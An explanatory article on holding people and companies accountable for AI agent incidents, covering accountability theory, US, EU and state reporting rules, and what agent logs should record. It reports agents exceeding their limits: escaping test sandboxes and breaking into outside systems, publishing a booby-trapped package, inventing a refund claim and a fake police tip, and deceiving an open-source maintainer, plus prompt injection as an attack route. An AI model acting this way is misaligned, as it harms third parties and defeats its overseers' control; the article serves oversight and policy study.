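# Incident-based accountability for AI systems: records, investigation, forgiveness and repair

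## Accountability and what it needs from records

Incident-based accountability for AI systems is the practice of using records of particular events to make people and organisations answer for what an AI system has done. It mainly concerns AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps with little human supervision. A breach is an act that crosses a limit set on the agent or a limit that protects someone else. After a breach, someone has to find out what happened, decide who must answer for it, and settle what is owed to those affected. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security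 company. About half reached an outside party.

### A false complaint, with and without records

In a hypothetical case, a chain of bicycle shops gives an AI agent access to its company email to chase late deliveries and settle invoices. The agent tells a supplier that forty sets of brakes arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The supplier refunds the money and disciplines the man who packed the order. Three weeks later, a shop manager counting stock finds forty undamaged sets of brakes on the shelf.

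Suppose the company kept no records. The supplier has an email from the company's address and can ask for its money back, but it cannot get an explanation, because nobody at the company can tell whether an employee, an intruder or the agent wrote the message. Nobody can question the model's developer either, since nothing ties the model to the email. Running the agent again on the same mailbox would do little to show who wrote it. AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* (2026), an account of a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST.

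Now suppose the mail server kept a list of sent messages, with times and logins. The company learns that the agent sent the complaint at 02:14. The supplier can now ask more specifically why software could claim money without a person checking. But nobody knows why the agent sent it. A manager may have told the agent to get the refund by any means, a stranger may have planted an instruction in an incoming email (a trick called prompt injection), or the model may have made up the complaint. The company will suspect the model and the developer will suspect the company's instructions, but neither can prove it.

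With a full record, an examiner can read the agent's instructions, every message it opened, every action it took, the reasoning it wrote down, and a note of who granted which permissions. The record shows that a manager had typed "close the credit on the March order today". The agent found no grounds for a credit, wrote that a damage claim would be the quickest route, and sent one. Someone in IT had switched off the approval step in February because it was slow. The developer now has to explain why its model invents grounds for a claim, and the company has to explain why it removed the check. The manager has little to answer for. The packer can receive an apology that explains what happened, and the company can search the record for other false claims that no supplier has yet queried.

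A real case resembles this one. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 a model Anthropic was testing submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website, leaving the name and contact fields blank. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Because nothing in the form identified the sender, the link to the model had to come from Anthropic.

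### The actor and the forum

People often use "accountable" as praise, meaning roughly open and conscientious. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens separates this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. This section is about the mechanism, which Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

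The relation usually runs in stages, starting with the actor telling the forum what it did and, after a failure, explaining the failure. The forum can then challenge the information or the conduct itself. Finally, it passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, the loss of a post or bad publicity. Bovens insists that the *possibility* of consequences is part of the definition, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen secure redress without being able to formally punish anyone. The obligation to explain can be legal, informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit.

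Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and notes that each asks for different information and applies its own standards. In the bicycle case, a court would ask what the supplier lost and who had a duty to prevent the loss, while an engineer would ask which safeguard failed. Records kept for one may be of little use to the other.

Bovens was writing about European officials and agencies, so applying his scheme to AI companies extends it. His actor is a person or an organisation, so the extension needs care when an AI agent is involved. An agent can generate an explanation on request, but it currently has no money or office to lose, so the people and companies behind it must come before the forum.

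Accountability in this sense is narrower than several things that go by the same name. Responsibility concerns whose task or fault something was, and it can exist when nobody asks. English has separate words for responsibility and accountability, and Dutch has a similar pair, *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*, both derived from the verb for answering, as Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*. Legal liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. It is one consequence that one kind of forum can impose, and a company can sometimes discharge it by paying without explaining anything. Transparency means making information available. Bovens treats it as only a precondition of accountability, because publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the information.

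The events of 2026 show the difference between transparency and accountability. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provided transparency by disclosing that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, about a review with access to all the transcripts, which are complete records of individual runs. A reviewer who can read the transcripts and ask questions is much closer to a forum. METR cannot fine anybody, though a damaging public verdict would count as a consequence under Bovens's definition. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit that oversees AI, told companies that disclosure and repair were "not optional", which set an obligation. The consequences were unsettled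 because, as PJ Media observed, the unit's statement named no penalty for failing to report.

### Agents and the parties around them

An agent of the kind in these cases consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model its instructions and whatever it has read so far, and the model produces more text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request such as "send an email to this address with this body". The program carries out the request, gives the result to the model, and runs it again, sometimes hundreds of times. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write that a system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention. They also warn that an agent may start further agents to do parts of its task, each of which can fail in its own way.

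Many models also write out reasoning before they act. In one of the July cases, a model called Claude Mythos 5 built a booby-trapped software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The tool calls show little more than an upload, but in its reasoning the model wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then argued that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. An investigator can learn a good deal from this reasoning, but it is still model output and may not be a faithful account of what led to the action.

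Several parties stand around an agent, and one company may fill more than one of the roles.

| Party | What it does | The bicycle shops | The July 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | trains the model | the AI company | Anthropic |
| Operator | runs the agent for a given task | the shops | Anthropic |
| User | gives the agent its instructions | the manager | none: a test prompt took this place |
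| Outside evaluator | supplies or runs tests of the model | none | Irregular, a testing firm |
| Injured third party | suffers the effects | the supplier and the packer | three organisations |

In addition to these, a regulator makes and enforces public rules. In the United States, this role was still taking shape in late 2026. The White House unit had put a defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

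These parties see different things. Chan and colleagues note that the operator generally has access to all of the agent's outputs and could keep all of its inputs, though it may choose not to, to protect users' privacy. A company whose website or service the agent uses sees only the requests that arrive there. The injured party may have only the damage and its own logs. The company with the most to explain therefore tends to hold the best evidence. This is why the TechRadar piece tells potential victims to keep their own logs out of the agent's reach and to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. The advice is sound, though its author's company is in the security business.

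### Five links from record to response

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct, and having the means to sanction it. With AI agents, someone must first have kept a record, and someone must notice that the record contains a breach. The whole process then has five steps: record, recognise, attribute, investigate and respond.

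Without a record, the bicycle company has only its puzzled staff to rely on. Records can also expire. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. The Philadelphia tip went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government system after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. A victim that hears of a breach after four months may no longer have its own evidence.

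In the July cases, Anthropic had the transcripts but failed to recognize the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case, and within a day it found all three among 141,006 test runs. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. SecurityWeek reported that the search missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while compiling material for METR. They contained a fourth breach, from January. People could not have found the four breaches by reading, because the company had to scan roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

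Attribution means establishing which system acted, on whose authority, and who must answer for it. Without it, nobody has to explain a failure, even when everyone agrees that something went wrong. Attribution is difficult when so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the July cases, the test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That helps repairs begin, but it does not show an outsider which of the two companies should have checked the connection.

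Investigation can change the explanation of an incident. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their training to behave as intended), though it said the conduct in the PyPI case called for more training. By September it had studied the cases further and reported two alignment problems that recurred across the incidents at varying levels of severity: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

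If the forum receives a report and no response follows, the mark stays on the packer's file. The Philadelphia police got as far as a judgement when they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic responded by stopping the test process and restricting some kinds of internet access for models in testing.

### Permission beforehand and accounts afterwards

In licensing and pre-release testing, by contrast, someone predicts what a system will do and grants or refuses permission based on that prediction. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes a check of this kind in the voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026. Under these practices, an organisation should assess the risks before a training run or a test, and start only when its leadership is satisfied. Bovens would call this control, a wider category than accountability, because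 an order or a licence can direct conduct without anyone having to justify anything to a forum.

Requiring permission beforehand can prevent harm, but it depends on predicting that harm. Chan and colleagues argue that testing before release does not account for what operators and users later do to a model, such as training it further or connecting it to new tools. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe incidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems, so audits before release may not catch them all. The July breaches happened during pre-release tests, with the usual safeguards off to measure what the models could do, so the tests themselves needed records.

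The two approaches also reinforce each other. Actors who expect to have to explain themselves adjust their plans in advance, and a forum's findings about one failure can inform the conditions for the next permission.

The main objection to relying on accounts given after the event is that some harms are so large that learning from them afterwards is not enough. If an agent helped to cause a lethal epidemic, reconstructing what happened would not help the people who died, and no company could pay for the damage. Speed adds to the problem, because agents can take several consequential actions before a person notices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026) reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that failures may unfold faster than responders can react. People who think such harms are likely have good reason to want permission required in advance.

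Defenders of the incident-based approach reply that small breaches and near misses (events that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so) come before the large ones. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. There have been plenty of such incidents to study. Besides the murder tip, Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. The department processed none of them.

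The reply assumes that small failures have the same causes as large ones, and that people learn from the incidents they collect. Anthropic's September assessment gives the first assumption some support, since it says the company had already described milder forms of both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models. But the serious cases happened even though the mild ones were known, which counts against the second. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 cases in the public AI Incident Database, accepts that the database has fallen short of its original mission and instead uses it to study patterns in how developers, victims and lawmakers respond. Companies also have a motive to say little, because a candid report that helps engineers can help plaintiffs too.

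The other assumption is that people learn the lesson in time to prevent the next incident. In all four of Anthropic's break-ins, a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. If anyone had spotted the January breach in January, the company might have found the open connection before the next break-in, in April. It found the January breach in August, after three more models had gone through the connection.

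## When a breach counts as an incident

Even if someone at Anthropic had noticed the January break-in immediately, no US federal law would clearly have required the company to report it. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an article for the policy institute CEPA, that companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose and when after an agent breaks out of a test.

A breach becomes an incident when someone recognises it, describes it and gives it to somebody to examine. A company can do this voluntarily. Laws and official guidance set out when it must or should do so, but their definitions of an incident differ. The US federal definition depends on whether an agent crossed a limit, while European and US state laws mostly require harm.

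### Definitions that count crossed limits

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents that arise while organisations train and test advanced agents. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) where older documents used "AI" because an executive order told federal agencies to use the new term in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The change in terminology does not indicate what a given system can do.

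In the wording that the National Law Review reproduces, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions". These actions must "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident, although the risk of one was imminent or could reasonably have been foreseen.

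To apply the definition, an examiner has to show that the action was significant, that neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, and that it compromised one of the operator's limits, but not that it caused harm. The word "implicit" means that unwritten limits count too. The bicycle shops had probably never told their agent not to invent damaged brakes, but they would hardly have agreed to it, so the false complaint would qualify. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

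US law already defined a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. When an agent breaks into another company, the same event is a control incident for the agent's operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. CISA aims the guidance particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA, though companies that use agents in ordinary business can apply it too.

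### Definitions that count harm

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists them:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
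- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. If an agent deletes a hospital's appointment list and a patient misses treatment as a result and becomes gravely ill, the deletion may count as an incident. But some harm has to follow. An agent that breaks into the hospital's network, looks around and leaves has caused none of the four results, unless it infringed patients' right to data protection by viewing their files.

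The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose terms many regulators borrow, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harms much like those on the EU's list. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance on high-risk systems that it wanted its incident monitoring to follow the OECD framework where possible, but the AI Act's definition includes no equivalent of a hazard.

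Whether an event is labelled an incident or a hazard can depend heavily on the article being classified. In August 2026, EU officials warned that models had escaped their test environments. The OECD's public monitor of AI news filed the story as a hazard in *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) because the article mentioned only possible future harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that escaped models had broken into other organisations.

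California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, defined four kinds of "critical safety incident" as enacted. The first two involve death or bodily injury, either when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or when a model escapes control. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta.

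Each approach misses cases that the other catches. If an agent follows its instructions exactly and injures someone, that may be a serious incident under the EU definition, but it isn't a control incident. An operator that sets its agent few limits will also have few control incidents, however reckless its business is. Harm-based definitions miss breaches that happen to cause no harm, so two agents can do the same thing and only one will have caused an incident.

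### The reporting rules in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Training, testing and internal use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices | control incident or near miss | no fixed period | AI security centres at NIST and the NSA | covered, and the main subject | voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | serious incident | "without undue delay" | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | disputed | enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
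| EU Code of Practice | serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity | EU AI Office | disputed | applies to companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | state Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | in part | in force |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | essentially as in California | 72 hours | state authorities | in part | from early 2027 |

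Under the state laws, an injury counts as an incident whether or not the model is on sale, but deception does not count if it occurs in a test meant to provoke it. The European duty applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 73 of the EU AI Act contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

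The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A signatory must report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, or if it reasonably suspects so, and within 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. The report has to cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. The signatory must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*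 (2025). The European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Most of these deadlines start only when the developer learns of the breach, so a developer that never searches its transcripts never triggers them. The Code's 15-day period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's 24-hour period starts at discovery. Even if a rule had plainly covered the January break-in, Anthropic could have reported it in August, seven months later, and still met the deadline. The Code partly addresses this weakness, because signatories must also monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and outsiders a way to report.

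US federal reporting remains voluntary. Under the agencies' practices, an organisation first meets any legal duties, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA, then shares what it knows about control incidents and near misses with the two centres in the table. The White House's Super Intelligence Force was still designing its reporting process in the autumn. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required reports. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but Congress had not passed it when The Vanguard USA described it.

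### Hard cases

The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's models filed during tests were all incomplete. An examiner applying the US definition would first read the test prompt. If the operator told the model to complete and submit a form, the filing was instructed, and the mistake was to point the test at a real site. If the operator asked only for a draft, the submission was uninstructed, and the examiner would then have to decide whether an unfinished form is "significant". One such form takes up a few minutes of an official's time. But the last one came nine months after the others, which suggests that the cause persisted after the first batch, and an examiner who judged each form separately would miss that. The filings would not count as incidents under the harm-based definitions, because nobody suffered any of the listed harms.

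People disagree more sharply about prompt injection. Suppose a stranger had emailed the bicycle shops a hidden instruction to claim for broken brakes. The US text counts an action as instructed if an "adversarial source" directed it, and it treats the actions of a deliberately backdoored model the same way. No control incident would therefore have occurred, even though the supplier would have lost the same money and disciplined the same packer. The TechRadar piece calls this a blind spot for potential victims.

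The agencies' choice has a rationale, since an attack by an outsider calls for a different investigation from a model that misbehaves on its own. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes this point. According to MeriTalk, NIST may also separate the two in its general guidance on incidents, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. In practice, though, the shops would learn of the hidden instruction only by reading the agent's log, so they would have to investigate before they knew whether they had a control incident to report. A mixed case would be even harder to classify, for example if the stranger had written only "get a refund" and the agent had made up the lie about the cracked brakes. It would be safer to report any such case as a possible control incident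 and reclassify it later.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs, and no resulting harm. Eurasia Review warns against reading this as a failure rate for products on sale, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and some of the usual safeguards were off.

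Under a harm-based definition, the case is a near miss, or in the OECD's terms a hazard, because the maintainer's refusal prevented the harm. Under the US definition, it looks like a completed incident. The agent's permission to use the internet did not include permission to deceive a stranger, so it had already gone beyond what it was permitted to do when the maintainer read its first message. The case also shows a gap in who must report. The operator was a public institute, but the state laws and the EU's Article 55 place reporting duties on the companies that develop models.

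The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, easily meets the US definition. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the company's live systems. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. But California officials said that the attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This fits the text of SB 53, because the attack injured nobody and caused nothing close to a billion dollars of damage, and the clause on deceiving the developer would have required evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta think that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition, which makes it a poor way to learn about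 breakouts.

### The EU inquiry

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. By the end of July, both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The requests included questions on safety, and the office did not publicly name the developers that received them.

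On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation. According to Constantin's summary in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the same day that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, but she did not name the companies.

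In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

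The first of two open legal questions is whether the attack was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it was, because it caused none of the four listed harms. Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches supports this reading, at least for companies that signed the Code.

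The other question is whether the Act applies to models that are still being tested. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that these incidents fall outside the Act. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagrees, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

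The official's reading is reasonable, because an exemption for laboratory work makes little sense once the work has left the laboratory. But it makes the duty depend on where an escaped agent happens to go. If the same agent had reached only an Australian server, the AI Office would have no ground to act under this reading, although engineers would have just as much to learn. The Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU.

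### Near misses and internal tests

A brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends that legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its five other recommendations cover independent investigation, attribution, data preservation, safe harbours (promises of lighter penalties for those who report) and the follow-up of repairs.

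As evidence, Kara notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies that chose to disclose them, companies the agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but these laws did not reliably bring the incidents to light. Kara concludes that future incidents could reveal important safety failures without anyone being required to report them or share the lessons with other developers.

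The 2026 cases support both extensions. The serious breaches happened in tests, so a rule that covered only released products would miss them. In the near misses, harm was often avoided because of something outside the developer's control. A spam filter stopped the false murder tip in Philadelphia, and a maintainer became suspicious and stopped the malicious code. A less attentive maintainer might have let the code through, but the developer would have had the same problem to fix in the agent either way.

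The main objection is that there would be too many cases to handle. Axios has reported that tens of thousands are under review. The TechRadar author puts the number between July and October at probably over 80, well above the total that the companies disclosed. Test results would add far more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes how the company tested the model, gives a rate of 1.5 per cent for attempts to escape the sandbox, a sealed-off environment, in test runs where testers tried to provoke bad behaviour. At that rate, a developer would record 150 attempts in 10,000 such runs. If the law treated each one as a near miss, officials could spend most of their time reading about escape attempts that the sandbox had stopped.

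Requiring a report for every breach would also discourage testing. Adversarial tests are meant to produce failures, so a company that tested hard would look worse than one that hardly tested. SB 53 avoids this by exempting tests designed to provoke deception. But exempting all tests would go too far, because the Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's break-ins began as tests.

It is better to classify a breach by what stopped the agent. If testers provoked the agent and the sandbox contained it as designed, the attempt is a test result, and publishing the rate of such attempts is enough. If the agent reached a real system, or was stopped only by an obstacle nobody had planned, the developer has learned that its controls were weaker than it thought. Those cases deserve a report even when no harm followed.

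### Sorting by severity

Critics object that wide reporting would produce too many reports, and its defenders propose triage, or sorting cases by severity so that the worst get attention first. Existing rules already include this idea. California shortens its deadline from 15 days to 24 hours when lives are at risk, the European Code has a scale of deadlines, and the US practices recommend that organisations score the severity of incidents.

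A wide reporting rule could extend the same idea to less serious breaches. The attack on Hugging Face would require an immediate report and an investigation. The attempt to plant malicious code would need its own report within days, because the agent deceived a real person and only that person's judgement prevented harm. The 20 visa applications could share one report, since officials need to know about the recurring fault more than about each form. The attempts to escape the sandbox in the Opus 5.5 tests would appear as a rate in a periodic summary, with a separate report for any that succeeded.

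Grouping cases by cause reduces the load further. Irregular, the testing firm that worked with Anthropic, later traced its customers' public disclosures to a single issue in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media. An official would then have one fault to follow up instead of several separate intrusions. SC Media also warns against grouping cases too broadly. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw, while the cases at Irregular came from a faulty set-up, and grouping them together would hide that difference.

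Cases can be grouped only if companies describe them in comparable terms. Eurasia Review proposes a common format for near misses, with entries for the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The first two entries are especially useful because an agent can have permission to use a tool and still use it for something outside its assignment. A conventional security report that covered only stolen passwords would miss such a case.

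The weak point of triage is the person who scores the breach. Early on, that is usually an employee of the company with the most to lose from a high score. The facts are also still uncertain at that stage, so companies should revise scores as they learn more. Anthropic, for example, had revised its first explanation of the July cases by September. A score based on the harm that occurred would rank many near misses at the bottom, including the rejected malicious code, so the scorer should ask what could plausibly have happened. The US practices already recommend independent external auditors for an organisation's controls and detection methods, and the same auditors could reread a random sample of the cases the company marked as minor.

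## Recording what an AI agent does

An auditor reviewing a case that a company marked as minor needs to see what the agent did, because a summary by the person who scored the case will tend to support the score. Someone has to keep that evidence before anyone knows there will be a case. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) lists what its customers lack, including logs of prompts and responses, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions. It adds that evidence a company did not collect before the incident "does not exist".

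Companies can also be mistaken about what they keep. Brandy Wityak, who works on such cases at the security firm LevelBlue, says in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026) that clients have often replied three days after a request for logs that they could not find them or had never stored them.

### Consequential actions

Most steps in an agent's run affect only the folder it is working in. An action is consequential if it changes something outside the agent's workspace or is hard to undo. It also matters whose authority the agent used, because a step that looks trivial may depend on authority someone gave the agent, such as an administrator's password or the right to write in the company's name.

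| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Effect outside the workspace | Authority used | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | nothing to undo, but nobody can take back a secret | none at first | permission to read | usually not |
| Sending an email | rarely | the recipient may act on it | the company's name | yes |
| Paying an invoice | only if the bank or the payee cooperates | money leaves the company | power to spend | yes |
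| Deleting a backup | only if another copy exists | none until someone needs the backup | administrator's rights | yes |
| Starting another agent | the new agent can be stopped, but its actions may be permanent | depends on the new agent | permissions passed on to the new agent | yes |

Reading a file is the hardest of the five actions to classify. An agent that opens a delivery note has done nothing of consequence. But if it opens the payroll with a password it found in someone's email, the read belongs with the consequential actions, because the agent has used authority that nobody gave it, and the salaries are now in its context and may end up in a message to a supplier. Deleting a backup can look harmless because everything keeps working until someone needs to restore a file.

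In May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA and security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in TinyFish). A company that follows this guidance has to list the actions it could not reverse, and its engineers can use the same list to decide which actions need a full record.

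Chan and colleagues suggest that logs might cover only actions above a certain level of significance. That would save space, but the evidence about a consequential action often lies in the trivial steps before it. In the bicycle case, the agent's lie about the brakes can be proved because the log shows that it had opened a delivery note that mentioned no damage. A log that left out file reads would contain the complaint but no evidence against it. It is safer to log every step and use significance to decide only how much detail to keep and for how long.

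An ordinary computer may not log the files an agent copies. According to IBM's *They stole… what?*, operating systems such as Windows often leave this kind of logging off by default to save storage and processing time, since copying tens of thousands of files can generate tens of thousands of log entries. Where it is off, the agent's operator has to switch it on.

### What a usable record holds

In an early account of the idea, Chan and colleagues (2024) described activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, kept by the operator and by the services the agent uses. They left the level of detail open. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) asked for records of all inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component around it, such as the filters and the code that passes requests to tools. They worked backwards from the possible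 causes of an incident and chose items for the log that help tell those causes apart. Some causes lie in how the developer built the system, some in the task and the information the agent was given, and some in how the agent handled that information, for example by overlooking a line.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) draws on 23 experts to add the records an investigator needs when someone has attacked an agent. These include everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, the chain of delegation, and the messages between agents. The list summarizes expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested it on a series of real incidents. The paper also leaves open which items should be compulsory. Still, the three works agree on most of the core items to record.

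| Item | What an examiner can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact input to the model at each step | whether an instruction or a warning reached the model |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | whether the operator had asked for the behaviour |
| Tool calls and their results | whether the agent chose badly or a tool failed |
| Refused actions | whether the agent met a limit and looked for a way round it |
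| Model version and settings | whether an update changed the behaviour, and which model to rerun |
| Permissions and approvals in force | whether the agent exceeded its authority or had been given too much |
| Parent agent and original requester | where an instruction started |
| Timestamps | the order of events across several systems |

The exact input matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run gets too long, the program around the model typically drops or summarises the older part. Suppose the bicycle shops had told their agent never to claim damage without a photograph, and the program had cut that line at step 140 to make room for more emails. If the log recorded only what the company wrote, the agent would appear to have ignored the rule. A log of what the model received would show that the rule was gone by then, and that the program needed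 fixing, not the model. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker's text may be in the input only briefly and leave no other trace, so they want the full input stored in a tamper-proof form.

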